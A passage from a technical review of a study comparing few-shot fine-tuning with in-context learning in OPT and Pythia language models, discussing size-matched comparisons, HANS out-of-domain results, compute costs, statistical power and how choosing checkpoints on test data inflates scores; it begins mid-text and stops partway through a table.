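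- OPT-30B needs about 480 GB, which fits into the 640 GB available.
- OPT-66B, the next size, needs about 1,056 GB.

Running OPT-66B takes only about 132 GB at two bytes per weight, less than fine-tuning it would. A size-matched study is therefore limited to models the researchers can fine-tune, even if they could prompt a bigger one. Mosbach and colleagues expect their trends to hold for larger models but could not test this. If in-context learning gains more than fine-tuning beyond 30 billion parameters, their experiments would not show it.

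A single model family could also happen to suit one of the methods, so the researchers repeated the RTE experiments with Pythia, another family of decoders, all trained on the same data in the same order.

### The labelled examples

For each run, Mosbach and colleagues drew 2, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples at random from the in-domain training set, with equal numbers per label. The main comparison uses 16 because 32 RTE demonstrations exceed OPT's 2,048-token context window. They tested in-context learning with 2, 16 and, where the context window allowed, 32 demonstrations. Only fine-tuning could use the larger sets, so those runs measure how fine-tuning scales with data rather than compare the two methods.

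Balancing the labels removes one source of noise. About 37% of QQP pairs are duplicates, so an unbalanced random draw of 16 pairs would contain about six duplicates on average, and often as few as four or as many as eight. A model might then favor "not duplicate" because most of its examples had that label. But the balanced examples no longer reflect how common each label is in the test data. They don't teach a model to prefer the more common label, which the majority baseline always predicts, so the baseline is harder to beat on QQP and PAWS-QQP than on the nearly balanced entailment datasets.

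The ten data seeds vary both the examples and their order in the prompt, and order can strongly affect the predictions. Order should matter much less in fine-tuning here, because all 16 examples fit into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each weight update. The spread across seeds therefore reflects both the choice and order of examples for in-context learning, but mainly the choice for fine-tuning. Separating the two effects would require testing several orderings of each set.

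Ten runs per method can detect only fairly large differences. Mosbach and colleagues compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average accuracy over the runs of one method, s their standard deviation and n the number of runs. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. Suppose that accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups. The standard error is then √(25/10 + 25/10) = 2.2 points, and the averages must differ by about 4.7 points to reach significance. With a standard deviation of 10 points, they must differ by about 9.4. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a gap that a practitioner would care about.

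The test treats the two groups of runs as independent. If both methods use the same ten sets, a study could instead compute the difference between the methods on each set and test whether the average difference is zero. This would remove the variation caused by some sets being more helpful than others for both methods.

Mosbach and colleagues tested every size of prompted model against every size of fine-tuned model, for 49 comparisons per dataset. Only seven of these, on the diagonal of the grid, compare the two methods on the same model. In the other 42, they deliberately repeated the size mismatch of the 2022 studies, which shows how much a difference in size can change the result.

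### The datasets

Three choices about the data narrow what the comparison can establish.

The first is the removal of the neutral pairs from MNLI, which leaves it with the same two labels as RTE and HANS. Random guessing therefore scores 50% both in and out of domain, unlike in the comparison by Si and colleagues. But every MNLI example labeled "No" is now a contradiction, meaning that the hypothesis must be false if the premise is true. Non-entailed pairs in HANS would often be neutral if there were three labels. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" leaves open whether the doctor also paid the actor. A model adapted on MNLI therefore has to apply "No" to a kind of pair that was not in its examples. Both methods face this difficulty, but it may not matter much in practice, since fine-tuning gave very similar results when Mosbach and colleagues merged the neutral pairs with the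 contradictions instead.

The second choice is to use only the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Preliminary experiments had shown similar trends on the other two parts, but a comparison limited to lexical overlap cannot show whether fine-tuning or in-context learning performs better on those parts, where GPT-3 got many more of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

Third, Mosbach and colleagues measured in-domain accuracy on validation data, as is common. For QQP they drew 1,000 validation pairs at random, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at an accuracy near the majority baseline of 63%. The lexical-overlap part of HANS has 10,000 pairs, so its standard error is at most 0.5 points. Differences of several points between seeds on HANS must therefore come almost entirely from the adapted models.

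### Patterns and scoring

For in-context learning, Mosbach and colleagues tried all three patterns (minimal, gpt-3 and eval-harness) on the entailment datasets. Only two of them applied to QQP. At 16 examples, running each pattern with ten data seeds on seven models makes 210 prompted runs each for MNLI and RTE and 140 for QQP.

Trying several patterns guards against judging in-context learning by one unlucky wording, but it does not isolate the effect of the wording. On the entailment datasets, the eval-harness pattern also has its own label words, so any difference in its performance could come from the instruction, the label words or both.

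Fine-tuning used only the minimal pattern, a choice for which Mosbach and colleagues cite *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2021). Logan and colleagues found that fine-tuning with "null prompts", which contain neither an instruction nor demonstrations, is about as accurate as fine-tuning with manually tuned prompts on a wide range of tasks. The training examples can evidently replace the instruction. With a minimal pattern, the researcher also doesn't have to search for a good wording, which is difficult with 16 labelled examples.

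Another way to deal with patterns is to report the median accuracy across them. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) did this in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, evaluating their fine-tuned models with every template in a public collection. The median describes the accuracy a user can expect with an ordinary template, and nobody has to pick the best template after seeing the scores.

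Both methods are scored by the same rule. If one method could write any text, some of its errors would be answers in the wrong format. Mosbach and colleagues also left out refinements such as calibration, which corrects a prompted model's bias towards one of the label words. They argue that such techniques usually work for both methods and should improve both. Calibration plausibly does, but it may not help both equally, because fine-tuning on balanced examples can already reduce a bias towards Yes that a prompted model may still have.

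A size-matched comparison would mean little if the researchers had implemented in-context learning badly, but one result suggests they did not. OPT-30B averaged 61.7% on RTE with their prompts, close to the 62.0% that OPT's developers had reported.

### The training recipe

Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
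| Schedule | linear increase over the first 10% of updates, then constant |
| Epochs | 40 |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Dropout | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's values during training, here a tenth of the affected values at a time, to make the network less likely to depend too much on any of them. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, but here it is set to 0, which turns it off.

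With 16 examples and a batch size of 32, the entire training set fits in one incomplete batch, so each epoch produces one update and 40 epochs produce 40. The formula in the paper divides the number of examples by the batch size and multiplies by the number of epochs, which gives 16/32 · 40 = 20, because it counts the half-full batch as half an update. With 128 examples, each epoch has four full batches, so both methods give 160 updates.

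If 16 examples give 40 updates, the learning rate at update t is

η(t) = 0.00001 · min(1, t/4),

so it reaches its full value at the fourth update. AdamW scales each weight's step so that it is usually no larger than the learning rate. Over the whole run, a single weight can therefore move by only about 0.0004. Such small changes can still alter a model's answers completely when they occur in billions of weights at once, but they are a long way from retraining the model.

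The recipe follows recommendations from *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), an earlier paper with Mosbach as first author. That paper identifies two problems behind unstable fine-tuning. In some runs, the gradients become very small early in training and the model barely learns. In others, training succeeds, but models that fit their training data almost equally well differ widely on new data. Starting with a low learning rate and training for many epochs can help with the first problem. The second is a reason to run several seeds with any recipe.

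Fixing the settings in advance stops researchers from adjusting fine-tuning separately for each test, and 16 examples leave little data to tune on anyway. Liu and colleagues used one recipe for all their tasks for the same reason. But the recommendations came from work on BERT, an encoder with a few hundred million parameters at most, and the study applies them unchanged to decoders with up to 30 billion. A learning rate that suits OPT-125M may be too high or too low for OPT-30B, so poor results at one size could come from the recipe rather than from fine-tuning itself.

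Because the number of epochs is fixed, going from 16 to 128 examples also raises the number of updates from 40 to 160. A model that generalizes better with more examples has therefore also trained for longer. To separate the effect of more examples from that of longer training, one would have to train on 16 examples for 160 epochs as well.

### What stayed unequal

The main significance tests compare in-context learning with the gpt-3 pattern to fine-tuning with the minimal pattern. The prompts therefore include "Yes or No?" after every pair of sentences, while the fine-tuning inputs have only a question mark. This seems to favor in-context learning, but using the minimal pattern for both would not obviously be fairer, because it tells a prompted model little about the task, which a fine-tuned model can learn through its updates. Running both methods with both patterns would show how much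 the wording contributes. Until someone does this, the tests compare two reasonable combinations of method and pattern rather than the methods alone.

Fine-tuning also produces many candidate models. Forty updates on one set of examples yield up to 40 checkpoints, whereas a prompt with a given pattern and order of demonstrations yields one set of predictions. Picking the checkpoint with the best score on a test set gives fine-tuning extra chances to do well on that set, and the size of this advantage depends on which score is used to pick.

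The methods also weren't tuned equally. In-context learning had up to three patterns and no other settings to adjust, while fine-tuning had one pattern and a fixed training recipe. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) later proposed comparing each method at its best settings. That shows what each method can achieve, but a user with 16 examples may have no reliable way to find those settings.

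### Comparing the costs

Computation is particularly hard to equalize because fine-tuning adds it during training, while in-context learning adds it to every prediction. Liu and colleagues estimate that a decoder with N parameters needs 2N arithmetic operations per token to make a prediction and 6N per token in training. Adding k demonstrations, each about as long as the query, multiplies the computation for a prediction by about k + 1.

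Take 1,000 queries, 16 demonstrations and 60 tokens for each query and demonstration. A prompted model processes 17 · 60 = 1,020 tokens per query and 1,020,000 in total. A fine-tuned model processes only the queries, which come to 60,000 tokens. Its training runs over the 16 examples 40 times, adding 16 · 60 · 40 = 38,400 tokens. Each training token costs as much as three prediction tokens, so training is equivalent to 115,200 of them:

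| | Demonstrations or training | Queries | Total, in prediction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 960,000 | 60,000 | 1,020,000 |
| In-context learning, demonstrations cached | 960 | 60,000 | 60,960 |
| Fine-tuning | 115,200 | 60,000 | 175,200 |

Without caching, in-context learning takes almost six times as much compute as fine-tuning. It takes less only when there are few queries. If each of the k examples has L tokens and training lasts E epochs, fine-tuning takes 6N · k · L · E operations and then saves 2N · k · L on each query. The two methods therefore use equal compute after 3E queries, or 120 queries for 40 epochs, whatever the number or length of the examples.

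The middle row of the table reverses the ranking. A decoder processes text from left to right, so its internal results for the demonstrations do not depend on the query that follows. A program can compute these results once and reuse them as long as the demonstrations stay the same. The new tokens must still attend to the stored ones, but for OPT-30B this adds only about 2% to the computation for each query. Fine-tuning then saves so little computation per query that it would take tens of thousands of queries to make up for the computation used in training.

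Caching needs little memory in this case. *μ-MoE* (2025), a paper on making language models more efficient, lists OPT-30B as having 48 layers with 7,168 values per token. In every layer, the cache holds two sets of these values for each of the 960 demonstration tokens, which takes about 1.3 GB at two bytes per value. A separate fine-tuned copy of OPT-30B takes up 60 GB. The cache can become a burden with longer prompts and larger models. Liu and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 would need over 144 GB to cache 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each, at four bytes per value.

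Running an experiment can also take a different amount of compute than using its result. A researcher who scores all 40 checkpoints on 1,000 validation examples of 60 tokens processes 2.4 million tokens, more than twice as many as uncached in-context learning requires for its 1,000 queries. In this example, choosing a checkpoint takes about 20 times as much compute as training the model.

Differences in model size can distort comparisons of computation as well as accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model, an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters, needs over 1,000 times less computation per prediction than GPT-3 with 41 demonstrations. This gap is the product of three factors in their figures: GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters, each token passes through only half of an encoder-decoder, and the demonstrations make the input 40 times as long. Only the last factor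 comes from using in-context learning instead of fine-tuning, and caching would remove most of it.

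## What the matched runs found

In experiments by Mosbach and colleagues, in-context learning never beat fine-tuning on HANS by more than 2 points when both methods used 16 examples and models of the same size. The two methods scored about the same with the small OPT models and the largest one, but fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

For each fine-tuning run, these results use the checkpoint with the highest in-domain accuracy. Choosing this way requires no labelled out-of-domain data, so it suits someone who doesn't yet know what unfamiliar inputs a model will receive. Fine-tuning leads by more when researchers choose checkpoints by HANS score instead.

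### Equal sizes on HANS

The table shows average accuracy on HANS over ten data seeds, in percent. A positive difference means that fine-tuning scored higher.

| Model | RTE, prompted | RTE, fine-tuned | Difference | MNLI, prompted | MNLI, fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 350M | 50 | 51 | +1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.3B | 50 | 52 | +2 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
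| 2.7B | 50 | 53 | +3 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 6.7B | 50 | 62 | +12 | 51 | 60 | +9 |
| 13B | 53 | 64 | +11 | 53 | 61 | +8 |
| 30B | 60.5 | 59 | −2 | 56.7 | 57 | 0 |

The differences come directly from the study, which gives average accuracies only for prompted OPT-30B, 60.5% and 56.7%. The other averages were calculated from these two and the study's full grid of differences between prompted and fine-tuned models. For example, OPT-6.7B fine-tuned on RTE scored 2 points more than prompted OPT-30B, or about 62%. The calculated values can be off by a point because of rounding. They also depend on the two stated averages coming from the gpt-3 pattern, as the differences do. This is plausible because it puts the smallest models at almost exactly 50%, the expected score for a model that cannot tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

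In the significance tests that Mosbach and colleagues summarize in an appendix, fine-tuning with RTE examples did at least as well as in-context learning with them at every equal size, and significantly better at some sizes. In-context learning did significantly better on HANS only when the prompted model was much larger than the fine-tuned one. The 2-point lead of prompted OPT-30B is therefore not significant by their criterion.

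These comparisons showed no general out-of-domain advantage for in-context learning, though one should have appeared if it existed. It is harder to say whether the two methods are equally good, because the equal scores have different causes in small and large models.

### Ties between models that cannot do the task

A floor effect occurs when a test is too hard for every method being compared, so they all score near the lowest plausible level and any real difference between them stays hidden. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, the floor is the majority baseline of 50%.

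At the four model sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters, both methods scored within 3 points of chance (50%) on HANS. These sizes contribute more than half of the equal-size comparisons on each dataset, but a tie at chance is no evidence that the two methods generalize equally well. With RTE examples, prompted OPT-6.7B was not measurably better on HANS than prompted OPT-125M, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters.

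A model can score 50% on this part of HANS because it hasn't understood the task, or because it does well in domain but then relies on the lexical-overlap shortcut, which gives the answer Yes for every pair. In-domain accuracy helps to distinguish these cases. By the same arithmetic as before, prompted OPT-125M scored about 53% on MNLI, barely above the majority baseline of 51.2%, so it had learned almost nothing to transfer. Prompted OPT-13B scored about 73% on MNLI but only 53% on HANS, so it lost nearly all of its in-domain ability on the challenge set. The shortcut could explain this drop, but so could a general bias towards one label word. Separate accuracies for entailed and non-entailed pairs wouldn't fully settle the matter, because a model that always answers Yes gives the same results on these pairs as one that follows the shortcut.

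At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned models scored clearly above the floor, while prompted models scored at or barely above it. A user of OPT-13B would therefore get more correct answers by fine-tuning the model than by prompting it. These results show that fine-tuning starts to work on HANS in smaller models than in-context learning does, but they don't show which method is better once both work.

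Of the seven models, only OPT-30B provides relevant evidence, and on it few-shot fine-tuning and in-context learning were about equal. The claim that the two methods generalize similarly therefore depends heavily on that one model.

The accuracies are also low, so "equally well" here means modestly better than chance for both methods. The best average in the table is 64%, which a model could reach by classifying 28% of the pairs correctly and guessing at random on the rest. By comparison, linguists scored 97% on a sample from all three parts of HANS.

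From 13 to 30 billion parameters, prompted models gained about 7 points with RTE examples and 4 with MNLI, while fine-tuned models lost about 5 and 4. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the fine-tuned models may have done worse at 30 billion parameters because the fixed training recipe suited that size less well, or because a few of the ten runs went badly. If both changes continued at larger sizes, in-context learning would soon be ahead. Prompted GPT-3 scored 92.4% on the lexical-overlap pairs, far better than OPT-30B, but there is no fine-tuned GPT-3 to compare it with.

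### Accuracy in domain

Fine-tuning had an in-domain advantage in small models, which disappeared in larger ones. The table again shows fine-tuning minus in-context learning, in points:

| Model | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | +3 | +7 |
| 350M | +5 | +7 |
| 1.3B | +8 | +3 |
| 2.7B | +8 | +8 |
| 6.7B | +1 | −1 |
| 13B | 0 | −3 |
| 30B | +1 | −6 |

On MNLI, in-context learning beat fine-tuning by 6 points at 30 billion parameters. The true lead may be slightly larger, because the researchers selected each fine-tuning checkpoint on the same validation data they used to measure in-domain accuracy, which slightly favors fine-tuning.

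OPT-13B with MNLI examples is the clearest case against the idea that in-context learning is inherently more robust than fine-tuning. In-context learning scored 3 points higher on MNLI but 8 points lower on the HANS challenge set. Because it did better on MNLI, a weaker grasp of the task in general cannot explain its low HANS score.

At 30 billion parameters, the generalization gap gives contradictory results for the two datasets:

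| OPT-30B | In-domain | HANS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, prompted | 71.4 | 56.7 | 14.7 |
| MNLI, fine-tuned | about 65 | about 57 | about 9 |
| RTE, prompted | 61.7 | 60.5 | 1.2 |
| RTE, fine-tuned | about 63 | about 59 | about 4 |

Fine-tuning has the smaller gap with MNLI examples, but only because it did worse in domain, as prompted GPT-3 did in 2022.

In their conclusion, Mosbach and colleagues write that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at 30 billion parameters, both in domain and out of domain. Their results do not support this when checkpoints are selected by in-domain performance. On HANS, fine-tuning was 2 points behind with RTE examples and level with MNLI examples. In domain, it was 1 point ahead on RTE and 6 points behind on MNLI. The out-of-domain claim depends on checkpoints that the researchers selected by their HANS scores. The abstract's weaker claim that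 the two approaches "generalize similarly" is closer to the evidence.

### Unequal sizes in the same grid

The rest of the grid shows what Mosbach and colleagues would have found without matching sizes. These are some of the differences on HANS, again as fine-tuning minus in-context learning:

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 350M | −9 | −7 |
| 30B | 30B | −2 | 0 |
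| 30B | 6.7B | +2 | +3 |
| 13B | 6.7B | +9 | +7 |
| 6.7B | 30B | +9 | +6 |

The top row resembles the comparisons of 2022, with a prompted model about 86 times as large as the fine-tuned one. A researcher who had run only these two models would conclude that in-context learning generalizes better, while one who had run only the models in the bottom row would conclude the opposite. Everything except model size is the same in both rows, including the number of examples, the test pairs and the scoring.

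A difference in model size is therefore enough to produce the older conclusion, even when both methods get 16 examples. The models in the earlier comparisons also differed in other ways, so size may not have been the main cause in 2022.

However, the larger model did not always win. Fine-tuned OPT-6.7B beat prompted OPT-13B by 9 points with RTE examples and also slightly outscored prompted OPT-30B. Even a very large size difference sometimes had no effect. With RTE examples, prompted OPT-6.7B and fine-tuned OPT-125M tied because both were at the floor. Model size affects the comparison only when it raises at least one of the two models above 50%.

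### Duplicate questions

The experiments with duplicate questions were meant to provide a second task, but they provide little evidence about either method. Prompted OPT-30B averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS-QQP, more than 20 points below the majority baselines of 63.2% and 71.8%. Its best run scored 63.1% on QQP, still just below the baseline.

Fine-tuning did not do much better. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the QQP baseline. Mosbach and colleagues had selected these 70 checkpoints by their PAWS-QQP scores, so selecting by QQP accuracy would probably have raised the number. But they also found no clear relationship between model size and performance on QQP, unlike on the entailment datasets.

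They suspect that OPT-30B did worse than GPT-3 on QQP because it is smaller. It may also be that the label words seem to contradict one of the prompts, so that a model would be marked wrong for answering it sensibly. OPT-30B's average of 42.0% is worse than random guessing, which fits this explanation, but a strong bias towards the label "duplicate" would also lower the score.

A model that cannot recognize duplicates among ordinary Quora questions has no in-domain ability to carry over to altered ones. A difference between the methods on PAWS-QQP would therefore reflect their biases towards one label more than their generalization. Mosbach and colleagues focused most of their further analysis on MNLI and RTE, and they report significance tests only for these two. The lexical-overlap part of HANS is therefore the only informative out-of-domain test in the study.

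### The repeat with Pythia

The researchers tested five Pythia models on RTE, with the same number of examples and data seeds and the same patterns and selection rule as for OPT. The differences are again fine-tuning minus in-context learning, in points:

| Model | RTE | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | +5 | +2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +4 | +5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +1 | +8 |
| Pythia-12B | −2 | +6 |

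Mosbach and colleagues report that fine-tuning was significantly better than in-context learning on HANS at most model sizes. As with OPT, its lead was largest in models of about 7 and 12 billion parameters, where the two methods had close in-domain scores. In two model families with different pretraining, fine-tuning was thus about as accurate as in-context learning in domain and more accurate on the challenge set.

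The Pythia results support a fine-tuning advantage in medium-sized models. Prompted OPT models caught up with fine-tuned ones only at 30 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the Pythia results cannot confirm that tie.

In-context learning also improved less regularly with size than the OPT results might suggest. On HANS, prompted Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B had about the same average, and both were 4 points ahead of prompted Pythia-6.9B. Part of fine-tuning's 8-point lead at 6.9 billion parameters therefore comes from the prompted model doing worse than a smaller one from the same family.

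### What ten runs can detect

The 4.7-point threshold for Welch's t-test holds only if both methods have a standard deviation of 5 points. The runs vary more for some models than for others, so no single threshold applies to the whole grid.

The uncertainty is easiest to see in a confidence interval, a range of true differences that are compatible with the data. The 95% interval is

(m₁ − m₂) ± t* · √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

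where m, s and n have the same meaning as in the t-test. The factor t* is 2.10 when ten runs of each method vary equally, and 2.26 when only one method varies. A difference is significant at the 5% level if the interval does not include zero. This gives different thresholds for different amounts of variation:

| Standard deviation, prompted | Standard deviation, fine-tuned | Smallest significant difference |
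|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 5 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.5 |

The top row illustrates what can happen when models score near chance. If a small prompted model gives the same answer to every pair, it scores exactly 50% with every data seed, so its standard deviation is zero. A difference of 2 or 3 points can then be statistically significant, although neither model is of much use.

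OPT-30B prompted with MNLI examples is at the other extreme. Its runs averaged 56.7% on HANS, but the best one reached 72.3%, and Mosbach and colleagues write that only 4 of the 10 generalized well. If the other six scored about 50%, the four good ones averaged about 67%, the standard deviation was about 9 points, and hardly any run was close to the average. Even without that assumption, the standard deviation must be at least 5.5 points, given the average and maximum of the ten runs. A user who picks 16 demonstrations at random may or may not get a model that has learned something useful about word order.

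At 30 billion parameters, the two methods have equal averages, but the estimated difference is imprecise. The standard deviation is 9 points for in-context learning and 5 for fine-tuning, so the interval around the observed difference of 0 runs from −7 to +7 points. Either method could be several points better, and ten runs would often fail to detect the difference.

To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter, such as 3 points. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction. A common version requires the 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. With ten runs per method and standard deviations of 5 points, that interval extends 3.9 points to each side of the observed difference, so even two identical averages would fail the test. If the methods were truly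 equal, about 50 runs per method would give an 80% chance of passing.

### Forty-nine tests per dataset

Running many tests creates the opposite problem, because some differences will look significant by chance. Each grid contains 49 tests at the 5% level, so one would expect two or three significant results even if the two methods never differed. Mosbach and colleagues describe no correction for this.

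The tests in a grid are also closely linked, because all 49 differences come from only 14 averages, seven for each method. If fine-tuned OPT-13B scored unusually high by chance in its ten runs, it looks too good in all seven comparisons that include it. A single unusual average can therefore produce a large block of significant results.

Only the seven equal-size tests per dataset matter for comparing the methods. If all seven true differences were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by seven. With standard deviations of 5 points, this raises the threshold for significance from 4.7 to 6.8 points, and fine-tuning's leads of 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters would all remain significant. With standard deviations of 9 points, the threshold would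 be about 12 points, and at most the largest lead would remain significant.

Chance is a less likely explanation for these leads because they appear with both RTE and MNLI examples, and Pythia shows smaller leads at similar sizes. The RTE and MNLI runs are not fully independent, since they share the same pretrained models and HANS pairs. But ten separate draws of examples from each dataset would have had to favor fine-tuning by luck. The evidence that fine-tuning does better on HANS in medium-sized models is therefore fairly good, and considerably stronger than the evidence that the methods are equal in OPT-30B.

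The ten runs differ only in their labelled examples, so a small p-value in these tests means that the result would probably hold for another random draw of 16 examples from the same dataset. It doesn't show whether the result would hold for a different dataset, challenge set or model family.

### Reliance on one study

The evidence that the two methods perform about equally well out of domain comes mainly from this one study. *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models* (Mosbach, 2023) presents the comparison again, but in a chapter based on the same paper, so it is not a separate replication. The Pythia runs use the same training recipe and challenge set, so they check only whether the finding holds for other models.

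A later controlled comparison, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), reports instead that in-context learning generalized better than fine-tuning across several datasets. Its experiments placed all or much of the training data in the prompt.

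## How the choice of checkpoint and pattern changes the result

Fine-tuned and prompted OPT-30B scored about the same on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by in-domain accuracy. When they chose checkpoints from the same kind of training run by HANS score, fine-tuning was 6 points ahead with RTE examples and 10 points ahead with MNLI examples. The models, examples and prompts had not changed, so the difference came from the selection rule, which is the criterion researchers use to choose the checkpoint or pattern they report.

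### Three rules for choosing a checkpoint

Mosbach and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which checkpoint of a run to report:

| Rule | Labels needed beyond the training examples | Accuracy on HANS with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | none | sometimes good with RTE examples, usually poor with MNLI examples |
| Best in-domain score | in-domain validation data | good only in the largest models |
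| Best out-of-domain score | HANS | good in some smaller models too |

Training on 16 examples takes 40 updates with either dataset, so its length cannot explain why the last checkpoint did better with RTE examples than with MNLI examples.

Only the two selection rules based on scores have a full grid of differences between the methods. The next table shows the fine-tuning score minus the in-context learning score on HANS, in points, for models of equal size when selection is based on HANS scores. The "rise" columns show how much higher this difference is than under in-domain selection. Prompted models score the same under both rules, so the rise comes entirely from the fine-tuned models.

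| Model | RTE | Rise | MNLI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350M | +2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1.3B | +3 | 1 | +5 | 4 |
| 2.7B | +11 | 8 | +4 | 3 |
| 6.7B | +15 | 3 | +12 | 3 |
| 13B | +14 | 3 | +11 | 3 |
| 30B | +6 | 8 | +10 | 10 |

The change matters most at 30 billion parameters, the only size where both methods worked on HANS. There the difference goes from −2 to +6 with RTE examples and from 0 to +10 with MNLI examples, which turns a tie into a clear lead for fine-tuning. For OPT-2.7B with RTE examples, the difference goes from +3, close to the floor, to +11. The Pythia models show a similar change on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning's lead grows from 6 to 9 points in Pythia-12B and from 8 to 14 in Pythia-6.9B, and a tie in Pythia-2.8B becomes a lead of 8.

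Selecting checkpoints on HANS raises HANS scores but lowers in-domain scores. On MNLI, fine-tuned OPT-30B was 6 points behind prompted OPT-30B under in-domain selection and 10 points behind under HANS selection. On RTE, it went from 1 point ahead to 2 points behind. Neither selection rule therefore puts fine-tuning ahead both in and out of domain at this size.

Selecting checkpoints by their HANS scores also reverses the generalization gap (MNLI minus HANS). Fine-tuned OPT-30B then averaged about 61% on MNLI and 67% on HANS, a gap of −6 points, compared with +9 when checkpoints were selected by in-domain scores. Mosbach and colleagues remark that many of their fine-tuned models did better out of domain than in domain, but this remark is based on a plot of checkpoints selected by their out-of-domain scores, so the selection rule explains at least part of the result.

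### Why choosing on the test set inflates scores

A test score is meant to estimate how well a model will do on unlabeled data. If researchers use the test labels to help choose the model, the score instead shows how well the best available checkpoint could do for someone who already had those labels.

The size of the effect depends on how many checkpoints there are and how much their scores vary. Suppose that a run has K checkpoints whose HANS scores vary independently around the same average μ, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best one is

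μ + c(K) · σ,

where c(10) is 1.54 and c(40) is 2.16. With ten checkpoints and a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would score 7.7 points above average even if none of the training had made the model better at the task.

Checkpoints from one run are not independent, since each differs from the one before by a single small update. If every pair of them has a correlation of r, the expected score of the best falls to

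μ + c(K) · σ · √(1 − r).

With a correlation of 0.8, the gain in the example shrinks from 7.7 to 3.4 points, so 1.54 standard deviations is an upper bound for ten checkpoints. Mosbach and colleagues do not say how many checkpoints they scored per run, so the gain from selection cannot be calculated for their experiments.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, work out the same effect for programs that guess at random. If F(k) is the probability that one such program gets at most k of n answers right, the best of t programs has an expected accuracy of

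(1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n. On a test of 100 yes/no questions, the best of ten guessing programs scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 programs to reach that score by luck.

HANS is much larger than either of these tests. Its 10,000 lexical-overlap pairs give a standard error of 0.5 points, so chance in the sample of pairs would add only about 1 point to the score of the best of 40 independent checkpoints. Most of the 8- and 10-point rises in OPT-30B must therefore carry over to new pairs generated in the same way.

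But all these pairs come from only ten templates. A checkpoint can score highest because it happens to handle two or three sentence types well, and a different checkpoint might score highest on another set of templates. Even a real improvement is of little use to someone who has no HANS labels to find it with.

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images, has a more extreme case of selection on out-of-domain test data. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) examined a popular dataset in which answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. The dataset had no validation set, so the developers of almost all published methods used the test set to choose their models. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the image and picked answers at random, favoring those that were rare in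 training for that type of question. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method in their comparison.

They also trained a model with an adjustable penalty against relying on the question alone. The setting with the best overall test score raised out-of-domain accuracy from 39% to 55% but cut in-domain accuracy from 65% to 54%. Much of the improvement was on yes/no and number questions, which a model can get right by guessing the opposite of what the training data favors. HANS is balanced, so preferring one answer does not raise accuracy there. The example still shows why it is important to check in-domain accuracy from the same checkpoint when out-of-domain accuracy rises.

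Welch's t-test does not correct for this selection. It treats the best HANS score from a run as if it were the run's only score, so part of a statistically significant lead can still come from selection.

### What in-context learning has to choose from

With HANS selection, the fine-tuning score uses the checkpoint from each run that does best on HANS. In-context learning has no checkpoints, only patterns, demonstrations and their order. Its reported score is an average over ten sets of demonstrations with one pattern.

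This is a known problem in domain generalization, a field that tests models on data from a source missing from their training. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that methods with more settings and training tricks can do better when models are selected by test-set score, simply because there is more to tune. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) limits such selection to 20 test-set queries per method, one for each combination of training settings. It also rules out early stopping on the test domain, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint because of its score there, as happens when OPT checkpoints are chosen by HANS score.

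In-context learning would also gain from this kind of selection. With MNLI examples, the best run of prompted OPT-30B scored 72.3% on HANS, almost 16 points above the prompted average. It also beat the 67% average of the fine-tuned models whose checkpoints were chosen using HANS. With RTE examples, the best prompted run scored 65.4%, about a point below the fine-tuned average.

These figures favor prompting too much because they use the best of ten sets of 16 examples, 160 labels in all, while each fine-tuned model had only one set. The best of the ten fine-tuned models must also have scored at least as high as their average. Still, the comparison shows that selection can change a prompted model's score by as much as the disputed difference between the methods.

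Patterns matter too, though their effect depends on the model:

| Models | Minimal pattern | gpt-3 pattern | eval-harness pattern |
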